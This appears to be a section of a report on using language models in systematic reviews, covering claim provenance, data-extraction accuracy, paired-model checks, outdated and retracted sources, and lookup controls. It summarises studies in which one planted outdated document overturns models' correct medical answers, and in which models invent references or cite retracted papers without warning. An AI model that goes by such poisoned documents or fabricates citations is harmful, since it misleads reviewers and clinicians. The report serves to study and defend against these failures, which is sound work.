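Tracing an error to its source requires a record of which passage each claim came from. Many systems instead log their actions, such as searches run and pages opened. Such a log might show that an agent opened Trial A's report, but not which line of which table led it to write "a fifth fewer deaths". Rasheed and colleagues, writing in February 2026, argue that an action log cannot show why a claim is correct. Running the same steps again doesn't help either, because the model may make different choices the second time.

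They propose that agents store a link between each key claim and the passage behind it, and record whether the passage supports the claim or conflicts with it. The agent would test these links while it writes, since a reviewer agent that sees only the finished evidence trail tends to accept the same mistakes as the writer. Their proposed standard has four measures:

- provenance coverage, or how many claims have a link to evidence
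- provenance soundness, or whether the linked evidence really supports the claim
- contradiction transparency, or whether the report shows conflicting evidence
- audit effort, or how much work it takes to check

The argument assumes that checking a report must take much less effort than generating it, because an agent can produce a report in minutes and unchecked reports would otherwise pile up faster than anyone can read them.

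Checking by people takes far longer. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about 10 minutes per sentence, even with the agent's inputs available. In the DeepTRACE test, GPT-5's agent wrote about 142 statements per answer, so checking one answer at that rate would take almost 24 hours. The annotators' task was harder than a plain support check because they had to choose among six labels, but even at one minute per statement, checking an answer would take more than two hours.

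A review team needs the model's work and the checking together to take less effort than doing the same work by hand, even if checking takes more effort than generating. Twenty-four hours is very little in a review that takes many months. The premise that checking must take less effort than generating makes more sense for a journal or a search engine that receives thousands of machine-written reports and has no budget to check each one.

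A team should check every claim that its conclusion depends on, but a random sample is enough for the rest. If the sources support all 60 claims in a random sample, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the claims it sampled from are unsupported. An audit trail that links each claim to a source passage would make both kinds of checking faster. The team would still need to test the links, because the model that made the claims also chose the passages.

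### Figures copied from trial reports

Numbers for a meta-analysis need an even stricter check, as Trial A's miscopied standard error showed. In studies of data extraction, researchers usually have a model fill in a form from a set of papers, then compare its entries with those made by people.

Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, had Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro each fill in 22 fields for each of 91 papers. All four models ran on 2 February 2026. An entry counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after some tidying of abbreviations and number formats.

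| Fields | Examples | Exact matches, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 simple | Year, study design | 88.9% to 92.9% |
| 8 medium | Type of scan, country | 47.0% to 63.3% |
| 7 hard | Sample size, type of validation | 2.7% to 15.5% |

The scoring method accounts for much of the models' very low scores on the hard fields. No model's entry for the main performance result ever matched the reference, because of differences such as writing a decimal instead of a percentage. When entries were judged by meaning, the models found the right result in 89.0% to 97.8% of papers. Counting those entries as correct would by itself raise the scores for the hard fields to somewhere between 15% and 30%.

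Other fields probably have the same problem. One was a yes-or-no field for whether the paper clearly described how it had split its data. Random guessing would get about half of those right, but the models scored between 3.3% and 31.9%. They may have answered in a different form from the reference, or applied a different standard of clarity. Misreading the papers is unlikely to explain scores that far below chance.

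Errors in sample size are more worrying, because a reviewer who pooled trials using the wrong group size would give them the wrong weights. GPT-5.2 matched the reference sample size in 4.4% of papers and Gemini in 57.1%. Sulaimanov and colleagues attribute the gap to how well each model could tell the size of the main group from the other numbers in the paper.

GPT-5.2 was fully correct on 85% of fields in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), compared with 46.5% in the neuroimaging test. Vivekanantha and colleagues accepted entries with the same meaning and set the model's reasoning to high, whereas Sulaimanov and colleagues left reasoning modes off. The papers and fields also differed, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Accuracy can vary between datasets even for a single system.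 *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports 72.6% accuracy for its GPT-4o system on one dataset and 96.3% on another.

Models extract outcomes less accurately than background details, and outcomes matter most for a pooled result. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. The models made no error on 81.6% to 92.4% of background fields, such as study design and patient characteristics, compared with 27.8% to 80.7% of fields for outcomes such as deaths. The tests date from May and June 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the gap between the two kinds of field may well persist.

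Oami and colleagues also tested two common ways of improving a prompt. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference. Telling them to find problems in their answers and improve them also made little difference in most cases, but it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on outcomes from 27.8% to 63.0%. Nearly all of that model's original errors were omitted values, which are probably easier for a model to detect than misread ones.

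Models seldom invented data in these tests. Missing or incorrect values made up 91.4% of the errors that Oami and colleagues found. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at the UK Health Security Agency, where a retrieval system built on LLaMa 3-70B extracted 173 fields from 24 studies. Only two entries were hallucinations, defined as data that appeared nowhere in the article, but 37 were major errors that seriously misrepresented the study.

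Checking that a number appears somewhere in the paper will miss many errors. If the model enters the control group's deaths for the treatment group, the number is wrong but still appears in the paper. Oami and colleagues' definition of incorrect data covers values taken from the wrong population, outcome, time point, treatment group or analysis set. A form could require the model to record these five details beside each value, along with the sentence or table cell it used, so that the person checking knows where to look and what to compare.

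A blank field is also easier to catch than a wrong number. In the neuroimaging test of 2,002 fields, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly entered "not reported" 26 times, while GPT-5.2 did so 101 times. Claude's form would look more complete, but almost half of its fields were wrong by the exact-match standard, and nearly all of those errors were entries that looked like answers.

### Two models as a check on each other

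A team can apply Cochrane's two-person rule for outcome data to a pair of models that fill in the same form independently. Software accepts the fields where the models agree and sends the rest to a person, so it accepts an error only if both models make the same one.

How well this works depends on how many errors the models share. Suppose a form has 1,000 fields and each model is wrong on 10% of them.

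| | Errors that slip through | Fields that go to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The errors are independent | At most 10 (1%) | 180 to 190 |
| Half of each model's errors are shared and identical | About 50 (5%) | Just under 100 |

If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of the fields (10% of 10%), or 10 fields, and the software catches some of these because the two wrong answers differ. If the errors are shared, the models disagree less often, which might reassure a team even though about five times as many errors get through.

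In practice, models share many of their errors. Vivekanantha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in children and adolescents. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors were independent, one or two of these fields would overlap, but 15 did. Six of the 15 came from a single paper, so confusing reporting in that paper may have misled both models. Some of the 15 may have been different wrong answers, so at most 3.9% of all fields could be plainly wrong without a comparison of the two models' answers revealing it. Both models also gave incomplete answers on another 28 fields.

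Vivekanantha and colleagues emphasise that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but their table gives 339 of 384, or 88.3%. Both figures make the method look better than it is, because a team that sees two different answers has to check the paper to know which one is right.

Gong, Bang and Shin (2026) write in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* that using two models cut hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%. The figures come from Khan and colleagues' *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, which paired GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus on 22 publications from ten prostate cancer trials. In the 17 publications they kept for testing, GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated in 2.29% of its answers and Claude in 2.76%. The 0.25% is the rate only among answers on which the two models agreed.

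The comparison therefore leaves out the 13% of fields on which the models disagreed, where the hallucinations were concentrated. GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated in 27% of those fields and Claude in 41%. Using two models helped by showing which fields a person needed to check, but it did not stop either model from inventing data.

Hallucinations also accounted for few of the errors. When the two models agreed, about 6% of their answers were wrong, mostly because both had left something out. Those wrong answers made up about 20 of the 391 fields in the test, or 5%. Each model alone was wrong on about 10% of fields, so the result is very close to the example in which the models share half their errors.

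Khan and colleagues also tried to settle disagreements by showing each model the other's answer. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed fields, but only 76% of those answers were correct. Accepting them would save a person 25 checks but miss about six errors. A team that pools the results should have a person check all 49 fields.

Running one model twice is a weaker check than using models from two different companies, because both runs repeat the model's consistent mistakes. In Oami and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer in all three sessions for 56.9% of the outcome fields, but only 27.8% of its outcome answers were right, so it must have repeated many of its mistakes. Models from different companies can still both be wrong, as the knee surgery study shows.

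Pairing a model with a person may leave fewer shared errors than pairing two models. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found that the model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data and was wrong on 5.2%. The person has to extract the data before seeing the model's answers, since someone who has seen a plausible number may accept it.

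## Superseded sources

Some sources on the beta-blocker question no longer apply. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists routine beta-blockers for heart attack patients with a preserved ejection fraction among the standard recommendations that guideline panels later withdrew or narrowed. An old guideline that recommends them passes every check described so far, because it is a real document, its link works and it supports any claim that quotes it accurately.

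### Three dates

Whether a source applies to a question depends on when the source was written, when it stopped applying, and when the question is asked. Most databases store only the publication date.

Suppose a 2014 guideline recommends beta-blockers for everyone after a heart attack, and its publisher replaces it in 2024. A doctor deciding how to treat a patient was right to rely on the 2014 guideline in 2019 but should not rely on it in 2026. A reviewer in 2026 would still need it for questions about the past, such as why almost every patient in a 2019 trial was already taking beta-blockers.

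Always preferring the newest source can exclude the best evidence and let in outdated advice. Suppose a team wants to know whether beta-blockers help patients in a region where hospitals can't reopen a blocked artery. The team finds a large trial from 1985, before that procedure was routine, and a health website's page from last month that repeats the 2014 guideline. The trial may be the best evidence for these patients, since few researchers could now justify withholding the procedure to run it again. The web page is newer, but the guideline's publisher has since dropped the advice it repeats.

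Guidelines, laws and drug labels have issuers who can replace them on a known date, so software can check whether they still apply. A trial's findings have no such date and may stop applying to some patients but not others, so a person has to judge whether they still apply.

### How one outdated document overturns a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 *reversals*, questions whose official answer has changed. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each comes with two short documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one the old answer.

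Their first measure is the poisoning rate:

P = questions in E that the model gets wrong after reading the outdated document / all questions in E

E is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without any document, so P counts only errors that the document causes. The second measure is the applicability gap:

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

R(valid) is how often the model gives the old answer when the question's date falls in the period when the document applied. R(superseded) is how often it does so when the date falls after that period. A model scores 1 if it follows the document only while the document applies, and 0 if it always follows or always ignores it.

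Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in June 2026. It answered 92% to 100% of the questions in each domain correctly without a document, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The table gives the poisoning rates for GPT-5.5 and four open models, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
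| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |

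The open models followed current documents even more readily, correctly answering 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions when given the current document. (Ahmed and colleagues report this comparison only for medicine.) Teaching models to ignore documents would therefore be a poor remedy, especially since models without documents are less accurate about recent changes. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered every question about long-settled medical reversals correctly, but on recent reversals GPT-4o got only 76% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%.

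The high poisoning rates are largely due to how Ahmed and colleagues set up the test. Each "document" was a single line stating a recommended approach, under the heading "Most current retrieved documentation" and a year. The prompt also included an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge, so a model that gave the old answer was following instructions.

With a neutral heading and no such instruction, the poisoning rate in medicine was 37% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are better estimates for an ordinary retrieval system, though both models are small and date from 2024. Without the instruction, the "most current" label alone raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, so Ahmed and colleagues' claim that the label does not cause the effect holds only when the prompt also contains the instruction. They do not state which prompt GPT-5.5 received,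 so its 89% may also be partly due to the instruction. A real guideline is also much longer than one line, and its reasoning might make it more persuasive or its details might reveal its age, so it is unclear whether using short documents raised or lowered the rates.

The scoring is a smaller worry. GPT-4o, also one of the models tested, judged whether each answer was current, superseded or unclear, and unclear answers counted as wrong. Its labels matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers. The two human annotators initially agreed on only 76% of these answers, which suggests that many answers are hard to classify. Leaving out the unclear answers barely changed the estimated effect of the instruction.

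### Why dates alone don't help

To measure the applicability gap, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice ended. For each reversal, they gave four models the old document twice, changing only the date of the question so that the document was still valid in one case and superseded in the other. Some prompts gave only dates, while others also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

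| Model | Gap with dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two larger models switched correctly from the old answer to the current one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given only dates, and in 47 to 50 when given a stated end date.

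Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a failure to infer from ordinary dates whether evidence still applies, but those dates do not contain that information. A model given a document from 2014 and a question from 2026 can identify that the advice changed in 2024 only if it learned of the change in training. When the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates.

Their experiments on the models' internals support this simpler reading. When they copied the internal activity at the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other, the model's preference moved strongly towards the answer that fitted the copied date. Doing the same at the document's date had almost no effect. The components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare.

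Asking a model whether a document is out of date works poorly compared with giving it the document's end date. Qwen2.5-7B labelled only one of the 87 outdated medical documents superseded and called 76 uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Llama's correct labels did not keep its answers current. When a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated document, it failed to give the current answer to 35 of 53 questions it had answered correctly without an outdated document.

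### Storing when a source stopped applying

The most direct control is therefore to store a *validity interval* with each source, meaning the dates between which it applies, and a *supersession link* to whatever replaced it. For the imaginary guideline and trial, the records might look like this:

| Field | Guideline | Trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written | March 2014 | 1985 |
| Applies until | June 2024 | No fixed date |
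| Replaced by | The same publisher's 2024 guideline | Nothing |
| Conditions to check | None | Patients did not have their arteries reopened |
| Last checked | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |

Before the model writes, software compares the question's date with the interval in which the source applies. If the date falls within the interval, the software adds the source and its dates to the prompt. If the date falls after the interval ends, the software follows the link to the replacement and supplies that instead. If there is no end date, a person compares the source's conditions with the patients in the question. The date of the last check matters because an empty "applies until" field could mean either that the source still applies or that nobody has checked.

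*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a system that fills in such fields automatically. It splits each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the session timeout", "is" and "1,800 seconds". If a later statement gives the same subject and relation a different value, MemStrata closes the old entry's interval and links it to the new one. It keeps the old entry but no longer retrieves it for questions about the present.

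A fixed rule is needed here because text similarity can't distinguish a changed fact from a repeated one. Changing "1,800" to "3,600" alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. In Yadav's test, contradictions averaged 0.81 in similarity to the original statement, compared with 0.80 for duplicates.

When required to answer, an ordinary retrieval system gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for MemStrata. These figures are promising, but they come from easy material. Yadav, whose company develops MemStrata, tested it with one small model on sentence pairs that differed in only one value. On messier text, the share of statements the software could process correctly fell from about 97% to about 44%.

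The rule would also be dangerous in a systematic review, because the entry that arrives later always overrides the earlier one. If a team loaded Trial A's result for deaths and then Trial B's, the system could retire Trial A, although both are valid and belong in the pooled average. It could also retire the 2024 guideline in favour of last month's web page. A safer rule would let the software close an interval only when the same issuer publishes a replacement, and leave disagreements between studies to the team.

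### Ranking by date

Many collections have no end dates, so developers try to use publication dates instead. A *re-ranker* reorders search results before the model reads them. The one that Ahmed and colleagues tested scores each document as follows:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the document contains wording about one source replacing another, and 0 otherwise. As written, this bonus helps by raising the score of a new guideline that contains such wording, but it also wrongly raises the score of an old guideline with a notice that it has been replaced.

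Each question had one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were correct, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but 53% to 61% of answers were still poisoned. With no dates, the changes were small and one result got slightly worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document.

The recency scale may explain why correct dates didn't help more. In a collection that runs from 1986 to 2026, guidelines from 2022 and 2026 differ by only 0.1 in recency, which adds 0.05 to the newer one's score. A slightly closer match in wording could outweigh that. Increasing the weight on recency would help, but it would push the 1985 trial further down.

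*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with 7,316 questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football team. The questions were built from old and new versions of Wikipedia pages. For each one, a re-ranker had to find the one right passage among 51. Across 19 re-rankers, 84% to 98% of the wrong passages placed above the right one were obsolete. This would be weaker evidence that re-rankers favour obsolete passages if most of the 50 wrong passages were obsolete to begin with.

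Their comparison of remedies is more useful. They scored re-rankers by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right passages rank nearer the top.

| Method | Facts that change | Facts that don't change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B, unchanged | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM, which adds a score for dates | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B with tuned instructions | 77.7 | 61.0 |

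Adding a date score improved results on questions about changing facts but made them much worse on stable questions. An and colleagues had attached random dates to the stable questions and passages, so the loss would probably be smaller in a real collection, where dates carry some information. Instructions tuned by an automatic search, which tried many wordings on both kinds of question, produced the same gain without the loss. A team that uses a re-ranker with written instructions should therefore probably adjust those before adding a date score.

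Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, go further and estimate a source's validity from its age:

validity = reliability × e^(−β × age)

β sets how fast the source loses value. It is 0 for facts that never change, such as a blood type, and higher for laboratory results. The system treats an answer as only as valid as the weakest source behind it, and flags any answer below a threshold.

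Syed and colleagues tested this check on 897 questions about news, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured how well the validity score separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The validity score reached 0.479, no better than guessing, while the model's own confidence reached 0.556. The check flagged 29.4% of all answers but only 24.6% of the confidently wrong ones (84 of 341), so a confidently wrong answer was less likely than an average one to trigger a warning.

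They blame the test, in which every passage was already relevant to its question and the validity scores varied little. Another likely reason is that age is a poor guide to validity. If a trial's weight halved every ten years, a trial from 1986 would have a sixteenth of its original weight in 2026, even if nothing about the treatment had changed.

Using decay to rank documents worked better than using it to check answers. On a large set of political events, it raised the ranking score (mean reciprocal rank) from 0.197 to 0.293. In the news test, what mattered was which date the system used:

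- Ranking by similarity alone gave 45.0% correct answers.
- Favouring the newest passages lowered this to 38.1%.
- Favouring passages close to the time that the question asked about raised it to 48.8%, but only when the researchers supplied that time.
- When the software had to work out the time from the question, it reached 45.9%.

A review team knows what period its question covers, so it can supply this date itself. Some questions cover two periods, such as whether the benefit of beta-blockers has shrunk since hospitals began reopening arteries. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 search systems on questions that need evidence from more than one period. The first ten results from the best system covered 71.4% of the required periods. Filtering out old documents would make such gaps worse.

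### Old claims with new dates

All these rankings rely on the date attached to the document, but a website can put today's date on old advice. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested this in a paper from October 2026. They used 144 questions about fast-changing facts and gave models a fixed set of web pages for each. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell as they added more kinds of misleading page:

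| Pages supplied | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Only the right pages | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages, plus pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same mix, plus old claims with new dates and invented claims | 43.1% |

The last row mixes republished claims with invented ones, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the new dates. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of dates separately by swapping those of the outdated and correct pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

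Outdated pages did far less harm in Hu and colleagues' test, where they lowered scores by about 6 points, than in Ahmed and colleagues' test, where they overturned most medical answers. The tests differ in many ways, but probably the most important difference is that Hu and colleagues always included a page with the right answer, while Ahmed and colleagues gave the model only the outdated document and often told it to follow that document. If this is the main reason, a team that finds an old guideline should search for its replacement and give the model both.

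Finding the right page doesn't guarantee a right answer. Hu and colleagues traced the failures of two stronger models that searched the web themselves. GPT-5.4 made mistakes in using the evidence in 88.9% of its 18 failures and mistakes in finding it in 27.8%, with some failures involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 26 failures, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. These samples are small, but the difference between the two kinds of mistake is unlikely to be due to chance.

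The simplest safeguard for a page that repeats someone else's advice is to record the date of the original. In the beta-blocker example, last month's web page would get the 2014 guideline's dates, including the end date of June 2024. If nobody can find the original, the page should not be used to support a claim about current treatment.

### Search dates and living reviews

A review can become outdated when new trials appear, even if all its sources still apply. With a fixed search date, readers at least know where the evidence ends. Cochrane requires teams to rerun their searches within the 12 months before publication. If a deep research agent runs the search, the team should also save the pages the agent read, because the same search a month later may return different ones. The prompt should state the date for which the answer must hold.

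*How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) gives the best-known estimate. It followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for new evidence that would change a conclusion or substantially change the size of an effect. Such evidence appeared within 5.5 years for half the reviews and within two years for 23%, and it already existed at publication for 7%. The estimate is almost two decades old, and the pace differs between fields, so it doesn't justify one expiry date for all reviews.

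A *living review* deals with superseded sources by repeating its search on a schedule, often monthly, and adding new evidence as it appears. Language models make this more practical because screening a few dozen new abstracts a month is one of the tasks they handle best. The team still needs an *update trigger*, a rule fixed in advance for when new evidence is important enough to redo the analysis. Otherwise, the team may update more quickly when it likes the new result.

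The weights from the pooling formula can help set the trigger. The two imaginary trials gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.04, and had a combined weight of 500. Suppose a third trial finds a risk ratio of 0.90:

| Standard error of the new trial | Weight | New pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 (small trial) | 25 | 0.95 | 0.88 to 1.04 |
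| 0.05 (large trial) | 400 | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.99 |

The small trial changes almost nothing and can wait for the next scheduled update, but the large one would change the conclusion from no established benefit to fewer deaths. A team can often estimate a trial's weight from its planned size in a trial register, so it can tell years before the results are published which trials would trigger an update.

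Other events should also trigger an update, such as a new guideline, a change in the treatment patients receive alongside the drug, or a journal's withdrawal of an included trial. None of them should change the conclusion automatically. A team that tests its pooled result every month has many chances to reach statistical significance by luck, and an upper confidence limit of 0.99 only just reaches it. The trigger should start a full update, in which people check the new trial's risk of bias and regrade the evidence before anyone reports that beta-blockers save lives.

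## Retracted studies

Unlike a superseded trial, a retracted trial may never have been sound, and reviewers often pool it before anyone discovers the problem. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials. The median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter of the retractions took more than seven years.

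### Corrections, expressions of concern and retractions

Retraction is the most serious of several notices that a journal can attach to an article. The definitions below follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Corrections and Version Control* and Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, which describes advice to journals from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). The right-hand column applies these definitions to a review.

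| Notice | Meaning | What the review team should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | The article contains an error of fact, but its conclusions stand | Use the corrected figures |
| Expression of concern | The editor has credible doubts but doesn't yet know enough to correct or retract | Run the analysis with and without the study, and check again before publication |
| Retraction | The journal withdraws the article, usually because the editors no longer trust it | Exclude the study and say why |
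| Retraction with republication | An honest error changed the main results, and the journal replaces the article with a reviewed new version | Use the new version |

An expression of concern can end in a correction, a retraction or no change, and sometimes it stays permanently because nobody can settle the doubts.

### Why withdrawn papers stay in circulation

ICMJE, in *Scientific Misconduct*, tells journals to keep retracted articles public and label them clearly. PDFs already in a team's folder and passages already in a retrieval system's index don't get this label. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, also mentions Wikipedia pages that rely on withdrawn papers.

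Researchers also keep citing retracted papers. For *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) drew a random sample in October 2026 of papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 he could trace, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had one such citation, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total.

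Gracia also searched for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models. He looked for 38,422 papers with retraction dates before December 2022, matching them by title and year, and estimated that about 12,229 are in the collection. He then examined 145 of them and found that for 115 (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

The count is probably about right, because Gracia found that 145 of 150 matches were correct, although an earlier check of 30 fell short of the standard he had set in advance. The 79% figure is less certain because one AI model, Claude, did all the reading. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool. Neither figure shows what a model trained on this collection would learn, because developers also train models on web pages, some of which report retractions.

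### What models know about retractions

Thelwall's April 2026 study tested whether three models without internet access could identify retracted papers. He chose 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted before October 2023, early enough that the retractions could have been in the models' training data. He gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the paper had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B correctly identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). Even when a model's answer was correct, the reason it gave for the retraction was often wrong.

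The models rarely made the opposite mistake of claiming that a genuine paper had been retracted. They did so 28 times in almost 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts. Thelwall considers it safe to ignore such claims, but a team might as well check them, since looking one up takes seconds.

Using models to assess the papers can't make up for this. Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods, and the answer was yes for 58% to almost 100% of articles, depending on the model and the journal. Excluding every paper a model flagged would therefore remove most of the papers under review.

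The models often answered that the text they had been given didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that their answers relied on a notice in the text rather than on recall. They did much better when the text included a notice. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models got eight of nine answers about them right. Gracia found something similar with EU laws. Five models picked the official correction 53% of the time when it was shown beside the original passage. When each passage had a date and a label, the four larger models picked the official correction 99% to 100% of the time.

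### Why DeepSeek cited almost no retracted papers

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question, such as which study concludes that a certain treatment may help against a brain cancer. They put the questions to ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-v3.

| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with invented references |
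| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 or 47 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

Yao and colleagues give Grok's first figure as 53 in one sentence and 69 everywhere else. The 53 must be a mistake, because they also report that Grok and ChatGPT used 59 of the same papers.

DeepSeek's apparently best result, a single retracted paper, came from its failure to find papers. It invented references in 82 of its 93 answers and never mentioned a retraction. Yao and colleagues also asked about 20 unretracted papers. DeepSeek identified none of them, while Grok gave the correct title for 16. A model that filtered out retracted papers by their status would still have found the unretracted ones.

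The questions asked for the study behind a particular conclusion, so naming the retracted paper was correct, and the error was not warning the reader about the retraction. ChatGPT gave no warning in 27 or 28 of the 74 answers in which it named a retracted paper, and Grok gave none in 37 of 69.

Warnings can be rarer when the question is less direct. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise doubtful. None of the reports mentioned the problem.

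### Nine free tools

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted articles, made up of the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted at the time. For each article, they asked every tool five questions:

1. Give an overview of publications on the article's keywords.
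2. Give relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the article.
4. Is the article retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

A tool handled an article correctly only if it got all five right. Vague wording such as "controversial" counted as wrong.

| Tool | Articles handled correctly (of 15) | Articles included in overviews without a warning (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
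| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are sold for scientific work. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on fixed databases that lag behind retraction notices, but they didn't test this. With only 15 articles, the difference between ChatGPT 5 and Claude could easily be due to chance. The difference between the research tools (0 of 45) and the general ones (36 of 90) is much harder to attribute to chance.

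The right-hand column has the same weakness as DeepSeek's low score, because a tool that never found an article scored well for leaving it out. Copilot had the fewest unflagged articles in its overviews but handled only four of the 15 correctly. The researchers later added a comparison group of genuine articles, and the tools found up to 90% of them, but this test used newer versions of the tools.

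Most of the articles were easy cases, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, probably the best-known retraction in medicine. The tools have changed since 2025, and paid versions may do better, but a team shouldn't rely on any of them to flag an obscure trial that a journal withdrew last month.

### Looking up every study

The control for retracted studies is a database lookup, which ordinary software can do without a language model. Retraction Watch, a news site, keeps a database of retractions that Crossref, the registry of article identifiers, now owns and makes freely available. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, the file is updated every working day. It lists the identifiers of the original article and the notice, the type of notice and the reasons for it. Crossref's lookup service includes both these retractions and those that publishers report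 directly, so the same retraction can appear twice.

A review team can use them as follows:

1. Store the DOI and PubMed number of every report of every study. The journal may have retracted only one of a trial's papers.
2. Match these identifiers against both sources. Some entries have no DOI or PubMed number, so match the remaining reports by title, author and year.
3. Have a person open each notice that turns up and read its type and reason.
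4. Remove retracted studies from the material the model uses as evidence. If the review has to discuss one, put the word "retracted" and the date beside it in the prompt.
5. Repeat the match before the analysis and again before publication, and record the date each time.

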